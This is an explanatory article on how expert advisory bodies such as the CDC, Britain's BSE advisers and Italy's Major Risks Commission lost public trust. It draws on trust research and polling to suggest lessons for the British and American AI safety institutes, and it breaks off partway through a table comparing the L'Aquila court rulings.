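# How expert advisory bodies lose public trust and what AI safety institutes can learn

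## What are advisory bodies and AI safety institutes, and what does it mean to trust them?

An expert advisory body is an organisation or committee that gives governments or the public technical advice but usually leaves the final decision to someone else. Governments have such bodies for vaccines, food, earthquakes and many other subjects, and since 2023 several have set them up for artificial intelligence. These bodies depend on trust because the ministers and citizens they advise can seldom check the advice. When a committee announces that a food is safe, or a testing team reports that a new AI model could not help anyone build a weapon, nearly everyone who hears it has to decide whether to believe people who know more than they do.

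Advising differs from testing, regulating and deciding, though one organisation may do several of these. An adviser gives its views and waits for others to act. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's AI testing body, sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter on 29 November, and his office published it the next day. A tester measures what AI systems can do. The same institute compared the hacking abilities of leading models and found that two recent open-weight models, which anybody can download, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator has legal powers. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 overview on the OECD's AI policy site, the European Union's AI Office can request information from developers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act. Deciding falls to whoever answers for the outcome, usually an elected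 politician. In July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Prime Minister broke up the ministry that had housed the AI Security Institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, a choice that no measurement could have shown to be wise or unwise.

Some agencies both test products and set the rules for them. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) used this example to show how different things are for AI. An AI safety institute normally only tests and advises, so if it finds something alarming, it depends on the developer or the government to act.

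### The British and American institutes

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. *AI Safety Institutes* lists three functions for such bodies: evaluating AI systems, doing or sponsoring basic safety research, and sharing what they learn among governments, companies, academics and the public. By mid-2024 the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore each had one, and ten countries and the EU had announced a network for sharing findings.

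Governments keep renaming their AI safety institutes. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and on 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI for short). In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

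The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit hosted by Britain (EA Crux Project, *US AI Safety Institute*). It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and by October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some agencies were still not following the order in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Developers normally use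 "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that outthinks the best human minds, but despite its new name, the centre tests existing AI systems.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assesses foreign systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Its work includes draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST is taking public comments on the draft until February 2027.

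The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Both are part of the executive branch rather than arm's-length bodies. In autumn 2026, the US centre's officials were also reporting informally to the White House, which set off a dispute about the centre's independence.

Both institutes rely heavily on the cooperation of the companies whose models they test. The US centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, and UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models", which developers grant. This cooperation matters most for pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's public release, when only the developer has a copy. Access can be black-box, which lets a tester send the model questions and read the answers, or white-box, which also lets the tester inspect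 the model's internal workings. *AI Safety Institutes* warned that the access companies had volunteered might be too limited for a thorough evaluation, and contrasted it with the EU AI Office's legal guarantees. An institute can download open-weight models itself, but to test other models it needs the continuing goodwill of firms whose products it may have to criticise.

Two other sorts of organisation work alongside the institutes. Independent evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models that they did not build. They have no state mandate, and they too generally need a developer's permission to see a model early. International scientific panels review research instead of testing products. The main one for AI produces the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and inspired by the UN's climate panel. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament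 (2025), a British minister cited the report's warning that danger might come from AI models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them, as a reason why the institute's work was critical.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the definition of trust that many researchers start from. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which trust can mean anything from liking an institution to doing as it says, and it requires having something to lose. The paper separates trust from cooperation, since an employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. It also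 separates trust from predictability, since employees can predict that a boss will punish anyone who brings bad news and be unwilling to take that risk.

Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that would justify trusting a body, whether or not anyone does. A body has legitimacy when people widely accept that it has the right to play its role and follows fair procedures. A body can have some of trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy without having all three. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the court's right to rule while thinking the judge incompetent, and voters may accept that a panel of scientists is highly competent while denying that it has the right to close schools.

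Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of what makes a party trustworthy, some of which listed as many as ten characteristics, and reduced these to three. *Ability* is skill within a particular domain, so trust in a good chemist does not extend to her views on taxation. *Benevolence* is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit in it. *Integrity* is the belief that the other party keeps to principles you find acceptable. They also included the truster's own propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and matters most before the truster knows anything about the other party.

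The three characteristics can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can be enough to undermine trust. Suppose an institute tests whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen.

- It fails on ability if its testers ask clumsy questions and miss a skill that the model has.
- It fails on benevolence if the testing is excellent and the report accurate, but the institute designed the whole exercise around what the developer wanted to know and never considered what the public needed.
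- It fails on integrity if it promised to publish every result and then publishes only the reassuring ones.

Hiring better scientists would fix the first failure but not the other two. The scheme is useful in practice because knowing that the public has lost trust in a body isn't enough to tell which failure needs fixing.

However, Mayer and colleagues designed the model to describe one individual's trust in another inside an organisation, and they warned that switching between levels of analysis causes confusion. Researchers have since applied it to groups and institutions, but a citizen's relationship with a government laboratory is much less close than an employee's with a mentor. Mayer and colleagues also hypothesised that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has learned about the other person's benevolence. If that carries over to institutions, people will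 judge a young institute first on whether it does what it said it would. Finally, the model's three characteristics are perceived ones, so a skilled fraud can score well on all of them.

### O'Neill on well-placed trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill takes up that last point by asking when people ought to trust, whereas Mayer and colleagues wanted to explain why they do. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she rejected the common claims that trust has declined, that we should have more of it, and that we must rebuild it.

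O'Neill's complaint about the supposed decline in trust is partly about polls. Someone asked whether they trust schoolteachers might sensibly reply "to do what?" She would trust one teacher she knows to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus, and a poll reduces that judgement to a single number. People also don't behave as their answers suggest. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill (2002) pointed out that people who say they distrust the water companies still drink tap water when they could buy bottled. She conceded that where nobody can opt out, conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. This exception applies to AI safety institutes, because citizens cannot avoid the consequences of a botched model evaluation. Surveys, despite their faults, will therefore supply much of the evidence about whether the public trusts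 such a body.

She called wanting more trust "a stupid aim". The clients of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who ran a huge investment fraud, trusted him too much. In her view, the aim should be for people to give and refuse trust intelligently, by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Her list overlaps with the 1995 model. Competence matches ability, and honesty and reliability fall mostly under integrity. Her list omits benevolence. That omission seems right for a testing body, or at least makes the standard less demanding, because the public can do without an institute's goodwill if the institute does competent work and reports it honestly.

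She argues that talk of rebuilding trust is backwards, because other people give trust. An institution can only be trustworthy and provide usable evidence that it is. Her example is the shop where she buys socks, which takes them back and refunds the money without asking questions. She considers this very good evidence because the shop has made itself vulnerable to her. A customer can also use this evidence without knowing how to judge the quality of socks.

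O'Neill is wary of more auditing, the usual official substitute for trust. She argued in the lectures that targets and record-keeping reward whatever is easy to measure and pull people away from their real work. A midwife told her that the paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. People also have to trust the auditors, and O'Neill saw no complete answer to who guards the guardians. She thought that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete.

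The hard part of O'Neill's position is judging who is trustworthy. Someone who cannot test a model's biological knowledge cannot directly assess whether the testers did it well, and has to rely on indirect signs, such as who pays the testers, whether rival experts agree with them, and what they did the last time they were wrong. Those signs are informative, but an untrustworthy body can imitate some of them, and she observed that deception often works.

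### Is trust easier to destroy than to build?

In the lectures O'Neill repeated the common observation that trust is "hard earned and easily dissipated". The American psychologist Paul Slovic had tried to support this with evidence in a 1993 paper, *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, where he called it the asymmetry principle. He gave college students a list of 45 hypothetical news events about a nuclear power plant in their community, some good and some bad, and asked how strongly each would raise or lower their trust in its management. The bad events had a much larger effect. Slovic suggested that this was partly because bad events are visible and happen at a definite time, whereas safe operation is a long run of days on which nothing happens. He also suggested that people find bearers of bad news more credible, and that those who distrust an institution tend to avoid the contact that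 might change their minds.

The only good event that moved the students much was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. This fits O'Neill's sock shop example fairly well, because the plant's managers had given outsiders real power over them.

The study has obvious weaknesses. It measured how students thought they would react to invented events, not how the public reacts to real ones. There is also no common scale for good and bad news, so the bad items may have been more extreme than the good ones. And many people had already made up their minds about nuclear power.

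Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, addressed that last problem. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found the same overall pattern as Slovic. But British opinion leaned against GM food, so bad news might have weighed more because it confirmed what most respondents already thought. To separate the two explanations, they compared people with different starting attitudes. People with clear views, for or against, interpreted events in line with those views, but among people in the middle, bad news still counted for more than good. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) had reported compatible results from two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply. Both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered, and that initial trust tended to persist.

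Other critics think that Slovic conflated social trust with confidence. According to a Chinese review, *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception*, Timothy Earle, George Cvetkovich and Michael Siegrist argue that social trust comes from a sense of shared values and is fairly resilient, whereas confidence comes from a record of meeting objective standards and is lost when that record is broken. In their view, the asymmetry applies mainly to confidence.

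Both qualifications make the principle less general, but neither does much to exempt an AI safety institute from it. An institute's standing depends heavily on its record of getting technical tests right, which is the basis of what the critics call confidence. Most people have presumably formed no firm opinion of a body that is three years old and has changed its name at least once. That would put them closest to Poortinga and Pidgeon's middle group, for whom the bad news still weighed more than the good.

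## How much trust has been lost, and what do people say caused it?

Slovic's students reacted to invented events, but pollsters have measured how trust changed during a real one by asking the same questions before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Their most detailed figures come from the United States, where people lost some trust in experts. The size of the loss depends on whether the pollster asked about science, scientists, doctors or one named agency, and on how much trust people must report to be counted as trusting.

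### Scientists and doctors

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 87% had at least a fair amount in April 2020. That share fell to 77% by December 2021 and 73% by October 2023, then returned to 77% in the latest survey, of 5,111 adults in October 2025. Republicans account for nearly all of the loss. Their share fell from 85% to 63% between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly moved since, while the share among Democrats went from 91% to 90% over the whole period.

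These totals combine people with a great deal of confidence and people with a fair amount, which obscures some changes among Democrats. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence rose from 43% in January 2019 to 55% in November 2020, fell to 37% by October 2023, and rose again to 44% by 2025.

April 2020 is also an odd starting point, because many people rallied to scientists and doctors in the first weeks of the pandemic. Trend tables from the Pew Research Center (2026) on *medical* scientists go back to 2016, when 24% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in them. That share was 43% in April 2020 and 29% in October 2025, so it has fallen 14 points since 2020 but risen five since 2016. However, the share with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 84% in 2016 to 79% in October 2025.

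Trust looks more stable over a longer period. In *The surprising truth about trust in science*, a feature for *Nature*, Pearson (2026) examined data from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their confidence in the scientific community since 1973. More than 80% have had at least some confidence throughout, although the share with a great deal of confidence dropped sharply in 2022.

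There is little sign of a worldwide collapse either. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They asked 12 questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness, and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. The first three qualities are close to Mayer and colleagues' list. The average score was 3.6, which the team called moderately high, and the United States ranked in the top third. People rated scientists lowest on openness, for example to feedback. The team surveyed each country only once, so we can't tell from the score whether trust was higher before the pandemic.

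*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) reports a much steeper fall. It pools 24 waves of an online survey of 443,455 different people across all 50 American states. The share with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, with declines in every demographic group studied.

I doubt that the true fall was that large, for three reasons that a third-person reader can check against the paper's own methods.

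The survey question changed in August 2022, from whether doctors would "do the right thing to handle the current coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak" to whether they would "do what is right". Perlis and colleagues asked 4,001 people both versions and found a strong correlation (0.76). People who scored high on one version therefore tended to score high on the other, but the newer wording could still draw fewer "a lot" answers from everybody. The respondents were also paid volunteers from commercial panels, not a random sample, though the researchers weighted them to resemble the population. The series also begins when trust in doctors was at its peak. Perlis and colleagues note that the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly in a Gallup poll had jumped from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020.

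Most people who stopped trusting doctors "a lot" still had some trust in them. In the spring and summer of 2023, 42% of respondents chose "a lot", 47% chose "some", and fewer than 3% chose "not at all". Pearson cites a survey in Britain with a similar pattern, in which the share trusting science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34%, while 84% still had at least some trust.

### The CDC

Trust in a single agency can change much faster. Since 2020, the health policy organisation KFF has polled the public about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American federal agency that advises on outbreaks and vaccines. In 2020, 85% of adults trusted the CDC, according to KFF's *Poll* (2026). When KFF (2026) surveyed 1,426 adults in January 2026, 47% had at least a fair amount of trust in it to provide reliable information about vaccines. The most recent figure, from KFF's mid-2026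 poll, is 51%.

KFF's figures show that the parties lost trust at different times. The Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary* reports the April 2025 figures.

| When | Trust the CDC on | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | the coronavirus | about 85% | 90% |
| September 2023 | vaccines | 88% | about 40% |
| April 2025 | vaccines | about 70% | 51% |
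| September 2025 | vaccines | 64% | about 40% |
| January 2026 | vaccines | 55% | 43% |
| Mid-2026 | health information | 58% | 49% |

The subject of the question changed twice, so the fall from 85% to 47% compares views about a new virus with views about vaccines in general. The party figures are also rough, with a margin of error of six points either way in January 2026, so the nine-point drop among Democrats since September is only just distinguishable from chance. The longer-term falls, by half among Republicans and by about 30 points among Democrats, are far too big to be due to chance.

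Whether Democrats or Republicans report more trust in the CDC depends on how the poll question is worded. In March and April 2026, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation polled 2,205 adults about the CDC's *recommendations* to improve public health. Half trusted them, down from 77% a year earlier (Grabenstein 2026, *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*). Trust fell from 92% to 34% among Democrats and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans, according to the poll report, *One Year In*. But when KFF asked about the CDC's health *information* a few months later, Democrats trusted it slightly more than Republicans did.

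Many Democrats may object to what the agency's current leaders recommend but still believe most of what its staff publish. A February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center is consistent with this. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* reports that the public had significantly more confidence in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than in the agencies' leaders.

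### The reasons people give

SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues' *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* reports a February 2022 survey that asked 4,208 American adults why they trusted or distrusted health agencies. More than a third highly trusted the CDC for information about the pandemic, and about a quarter highly trusted their state and local health departments. Under 10% had no trust at all. According to SSRS's *Trust in US public health agencies during COVID-19*, people with high trust did not mainly credit the agencies with controlling the virus, which is encouraging for any body whose results depend partly on luck.

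According to a summary by the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), people who only "somewhat" trusted the agencies mostly cited political influence and conflicting recommendations. The complaint about conflicting recommendations had an obvious basis, because agencies had changed their advice on masks and other matters during the pandemic. The least trusting people cited many more reasons.

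Complaints about doctors differed from those about health agencies. Perlis and colleagues collected written explanations from 200 people with little or no trust in physicians and hospitals, and used a language model to sort them into themes. The most common complaint was putting money before patients (35%), followed by poor care and negligence (27.5%). Another 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the most common complaint about doctors concerned benevolence and the next concerned ability, whereas the complaint about political influence on health agencies mainly concerned integrity.

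Stated reasons like these are weak evidence of what caused the distrust. SteelFisher's survey contains a good illustration. The least trusting respondents tended to believe that politics had driven the changes in pandemic advice, while more trusting people put the same changes down to science. Someone who already distrusts an agency will read a reversal as political, and will then sincerely give political influence as the reason for the distrust. The long lists from the least trusting fit this too, because a person who endorses nearly every complaint gives little clue about which one mattered. The researchers also asked everyone only once, two years into the pandemic, so they could not see who had changed their mind. (The CDC helped to pay for the study and two of its staff were among the authors, which is at least worth knowing about a survey of trust in the CDC.)

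People can also be poor judges of how an event affected them. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, predicted that the change would "rebuild trust in public health". Among those who had heard about it, 53% told KFF that it made them trust federal health agencies less, and 14% said more. About half the public had heard about it, so roughly a quarter of all adults reported a loss of trust. But overall trust in the CDC on vaccines was about the same as in September, so adding up people's reported reactions would have overstated the fall. Both results can be right, because someone who already distrusted the agency can distrust it more without changing their answer about overall trust.

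### Conduct or party politics?

People explain the losses in two main ways. Some say the agencies deserved to lose trust for giving inconsistent advice, overstating what they knew or giving in to outside pressure. Others say party politics caused most of the loss, because politicians told their supporters whom to distrust and the supporters listened.

Pew's figures fit the political explanation better. Democrats and Republicans watched the same scientists during the same pandemic, but only Republicans lost much confidence overall. The divide also predates the pandemic. Pearson reports that it emerged in the General Social Survey around 2005 to 2010, and that the sociologist Gordon Gauchat traces it to politicians who found, from the mid-1990s, that they could mobilise voters against an academic elite. Americans also lost confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials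 between 2020 and 2023, which scientists' advice about masks is unlikely to explain. Abroad, lower trust in scientists goes with right-wing views in some countries, including Canada and Italy, and with left-wing views in others, such as Indonesia and Malaysia. Niels Mede, who helped lead the 68-country study, suggests that political leaders with different agendas have encouraged their own voters to be sceptical.

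Part of the American divide may come from people changing party rather than changing their minds about science. The political scientist James Druckman argues that groups with lower trust in science, particularly religious people, have moved towards the Republicans over several decades, while graduates have moved towards the Democrats. Changing party wouldn't affect the national total, however, so it can't explain why Pew's total fell by ten points in 20 months.

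Politics doesn't explain the loss of trust in doctors as well. In unweighted 2023 data from Perlis and colleagues, about 51% of Democrats had a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals, compared with 39% of Republicans and 36% of independents. Even the Democrats were about 20 points below the national figure for April 2020. The change in wording and the end of the early rally probably explain some of that gap, but party loyalty can't explain much of it. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found low trust among people without degrees and among black and Hispanic Americans, whichever party they supported.

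The CDC after 2024 should be a better test, because control of the agency changed hands. If people simply trusted whichever agency their own side ran, Republicans' trust should have returned to about the 90% of 2020 once President Trump's appointees took over. In KFF's polls it reached 51% in April 2025 and was back at 43% by the following January. That looks like Slovic's asymmetry, but political cues could also explain it, since the new administration kept telling its supporters that the health agencies had been untrustworthy. The fall in Democrats' trust is just as hard to interpret, because they were reacting both to a president they opposed and to real changes at the agency, including the new vaccine schedule, and the polls cannot separate the two.

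In the Harvard Chan School's *Poll*, trust in state public health agencies fell from 80% to 66% between 2025 and 2026, and trust in local ones fell from 82% to 70%. Most of these agencies had new federal counterparts but not new federal managers. Some may have made mistakes of their own that year, but such a large fall across the country suggests that people partly judged them by what was happening in Washington.

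On this evidence, politics largely explains who lost trust in scientists and the CDC, and when, but it explains much less of the general drift from strong to moderate trust. The agencies' conduct probably contributed to both, if only because politicians can more easily discredit an agency that has publicly reversed itself. Surveys of this kind can't show how much it contributed, because everyone lived through the conduct and the politics together.

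### Trust and influence

Heidi Larson, an anthropologist who studies confidence in vaccines, thinks lost influence is a bigger problem for science than lost trust. In her view, people still trust scientists, but they also trust friends, relatives, religious leaders and strangers online who have been through something similar, and scientists now have to compete with all of them. David Bersoff of the Edelman Trust Institute agrees, and told Pearson that scientists are "losing the influence battle because they're outgunned".

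The international figures fit this argument fairly well. Larson's team found that belief in the importance of childhood vaccines fell in 52 of 55 countries during the pandemic, yet the 68-country study found moderately high trust in scientists soon afterwards. Social media platforms were the most common source of science information in 53 of those 68 countries. The argument fits the CDC less well, because trust itself fell there. Trust also still seems to affect what people do. Perlis and colleagues found that people with a lot of trust in doctors had about five times the odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19 as people with none, after adjusting for demographic differences. Among people who were unvaccinated in one survey wave, those with high trust were also more likely to have had the vaccine by the next. This is consistent with trust leading people to get vaccinated, but does not prove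 it.

Larson's point means that people might not act on an AI safety institute's warnings even if it scored well in a poll. None of the surveys described here covers such an institute. We can see the CDC's losses only because KFF had asked about it by name in 2020, before most of the damage. An institute that wanted to know whether a mistake had reduced trust in it would need a similar baseline from a survey that named it, kept the same wording from year to year, and recorded which party respondents supported. It would also help to ask separately about the institute's technical staff and the politicians above them, because Americans already distinguish between the two at their health agencies.

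## Why did official reassurance about mad cow disease and the L'Aquila earthquakes fail?

The pandemic polls could not separate what health agencies did from what politicians said about them. Official conduct is easier to examine in two older cases because investigators later collected documents and questioned the people involved. In Britain, ministers spent years assuring the public that beef was safe during an epidemic of mad cow disease, which turned out to kill people. In Italy, an official told frightened residents of L'Aquila to relax six days before an earthquake killed 309 people. Experts in both countries had said they might be wrong, but hardly anyone outside government heard about it.

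### How a "remote" risk became safe beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986. It spread through cattle feed that contained the remains of other animals, and the government banned such feed in July 1988. A month earlier, a working party of four scientists had begun to study what the disease might mean for animals and people. Sir Richard Southwood, who led it, was an Oxford zoologist, and none of the four specialised in diseases of this kind.

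Southwood's *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (1989) concluded that the risk to humans appeared "remote" and that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. It also warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this judgment was wrong. The working party relied largely on the example of scrapie, a related disease that British sheep had carried for over 200 years without any evidence that it had passed to people. They expected cattle to be a "dead-end host", meaning that the disease would spread no further.

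Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, shows how the government presented that warning over the next four months. On 16 February, the government told MPs that there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans". On the same day, Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, said he had just received Southwood's report. On 28 February, the House of Lords got a fair summary, except that "extremely serious" had become "serious". MPs got the same version on 10 March.

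On 4 April the Labour MP Ron Davies asked about the danger of eating products from cattle that had BSE but did not yet show signs of it. According to Hansard, Thompson replied that the Southwood report found it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health. He left out the report's warning. He also did not answer Davies's question, because the working party had recommended destroying only the animals that looked ill. Hansard also records that by 13 June the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, was telling MPs that the working party "regarded the risk to humans as remote" and presenting further steps as "extreme prudence".

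One omission from a short written answer proves little about anyone's intentions. But the version without the warning lasted, and ministers kept citing Southwood for years as if he had settled the matter.

Southwood admitted that his scientific committee had also played down the possibility that vaccines might transmit BSE, according to Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999). The members reasonably feared that a stronger warning would lead people to refuse vaccination, and that some would die as a result. However, the same article reports a claim that the Department of Health never told drug companies about the scientists' concern, even though the companies were best placed to act on it without alarming anyone.

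The group may also have faced pressure over money. Southwood said that before it started work, Sir Derek Andrews, the agriculture ministry's most senior civil servant, told him he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and said no record supported it, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998).

In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, which cast doubt on the comparison with scrapie. The government responded with more reassurance. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said everyone could eat beef safely, and MacGregor's successor, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

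Calling beef "safe" could mean that BSE was unable to infect people or that butchers were removing the infectious parts. Only the second claim had much support. In November 1989 the government had banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food, but the ban protected people only if slaughterhouses obeyed it. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord on carcasses. Abattoir workers who had heard for six years that the risk was remote and the ban a matter of extreme prudence had little reason to be meticulous.

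### March 1996 and the Phillips Inquiry

On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told the Commons that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten people under 42. The government's advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. Within a week the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new disease eventually killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

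A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk was remote, so they became preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. Phillips called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that people felt betrayed when the announcement came. He also found that officials had lost sight of Southwood's warning and treated a provisional opinion as established science. He criticised the working party for not dealing properly with infected cattle that looked healthy, the issue Ron Davies had raised. *FSA's Emily Miles asks "Why do we need transparency?"* quotes the inquiry on the wider damage: "Confidence in government pronouncements about risk was a further casualty of BSE."

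In *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, van Zwanenberg and Millstone are harder on the government. They reject the policy-makers' claim to have been ultra-precautionary, arguing that the government took too few real precautions and gave too little weight to what the science already suggested. Southwood himself came to a similar view of the agriculture ministry, which looked after both farmers' interests and food safety. In *'Too secret...too late'*, he wrote that the ministry was too secretive, was too soft on industry, and interpreted scientific advice too optimistically.

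In Phillips's account, the officials were honest but communicated badly. Critics add that the ministry put farmers ahead of the people who ate the beef, which would be a failure of benevolence, one of the parts of trustworthiness described by Mayer and colleagues. The evidence that officials believed what they said looks strong. But a ministry with a stake in the beef trade would have found it easy to believe that beef was safe, so officials could have been honest and still favored farmers.

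### The meeting in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy, since October 2008. More than 100 struck in March 2009 alone. Walls cracked and schools closed. An amateur seismologist, Giampaolo Giuliani, added to the alarm with predictions based on radon gas, a method mainstream scientists did not accept.

On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 tremor followed that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's national Civil Protection Department, rang Daniela Stati, the regional councillor in charge, and told her that her staff must never write such a thing about earthquakes. He said he was sending the Major Risks Commission, his department's panel of scientific advisers, because "we want to reassure and calm people" (trial documents quoted in Imperiale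 and Vanclay, 2019, *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*). He described the commission's meeting as a media operation, according to Blitz Quotidiano, which reported the intercepted call.

Bertolaso knew that nobody could rule out another shock, but he decided on the message before the scientists had met. He told Stati they would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors release energy, so the big one never comes. The physics is wrong, because each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. It would take about 2,800 magnitude 4 tremors to release as much energy as the magnitude 6.3 earthquake that was coming.

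The commission met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. The minutes, which Blitz Quotidiano published, include the view that there was no reason to treat a series of small shocks as a sign that a large one was coming, along with some caveats. Enzo Boschi, who ran the national geophysics institute, thought a shock like the one that wrecked the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but would not completely rule it out, according to a document of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament. Franco Barberi, who chaired the meeting, said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Nobody asked the regional officials in the room whether they had an emergency plan. At the end, Stati thanked the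 scientists for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

The public heard a much simpler message, from an interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, had given to a local television station earlier that day. He said that the swarm of tremors was normal, that there was no danger, and that the scientific community had confirmed that the continuous discharge of energy was favourable. He added that it was better to have a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. National and local media broadcast this interview instead of what Barberi and the officials said at the press conference after the meeting. Unlike the BSE warning, which had faded over several months of retelling, this reassurance was recorded before the experts met.

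There is some doubt about how clearly the scientists voiced their caveats. The formal minutes are dated 6 April, the day of the earthquake, and Blitz Quotidiano reports that Boschi later dismissed them as irrelevant for that reason. But a draft dates from 2 April, and an attendee told Imperiale and Vanclay that the formal version matched what happened at the meeting.

The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April. That day Bertolaso said Boschi had ruled out anything more violent than the earlier shocks. Months later, Boschi protested in a letter that the idea was absurd and that somebody had lied, Blitz Quotidiano reported.

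### What the scientists were on trial for

According to the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione*, prosecutors charged six scientists and De Bernardinis with negligent homicide and negligent injury over how they had assessed the earthquake risk and what they had let the public believe. The prosecutors accepted that nobody can predict earthquakes, as Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial* pointed out before the trial. Many people still remember the case as a prosecution of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. About 5,200 researchers signed a petition supporting the scientists, and commentators compared them to Galileo. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) calls the trial one of the most misunderstood developments in the field.

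On 22 October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. He held that they had given the public "incomplete, inaccurate and contradictory information". Many people in L'Aquila by custom left the house after a tremor and spent the night outdoors. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* explains that the court saw the reassurance as the main, if not the only, reason the victims stayed home that night. This was hard to prove because the court had to rely on relatives' memories of what the dead had said and done.

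On 10 November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The Supreme Court upheld both decisions on 20 November 2015. This comparison, based on Imperiale and Vanclay, shows that the two lower courts disagreed on nearly every important point.

| Question | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of meeting was it? | A proper commission meeting, and the scientists knew its public role | An emergency consultation without a quorum, giving advice only to the department |
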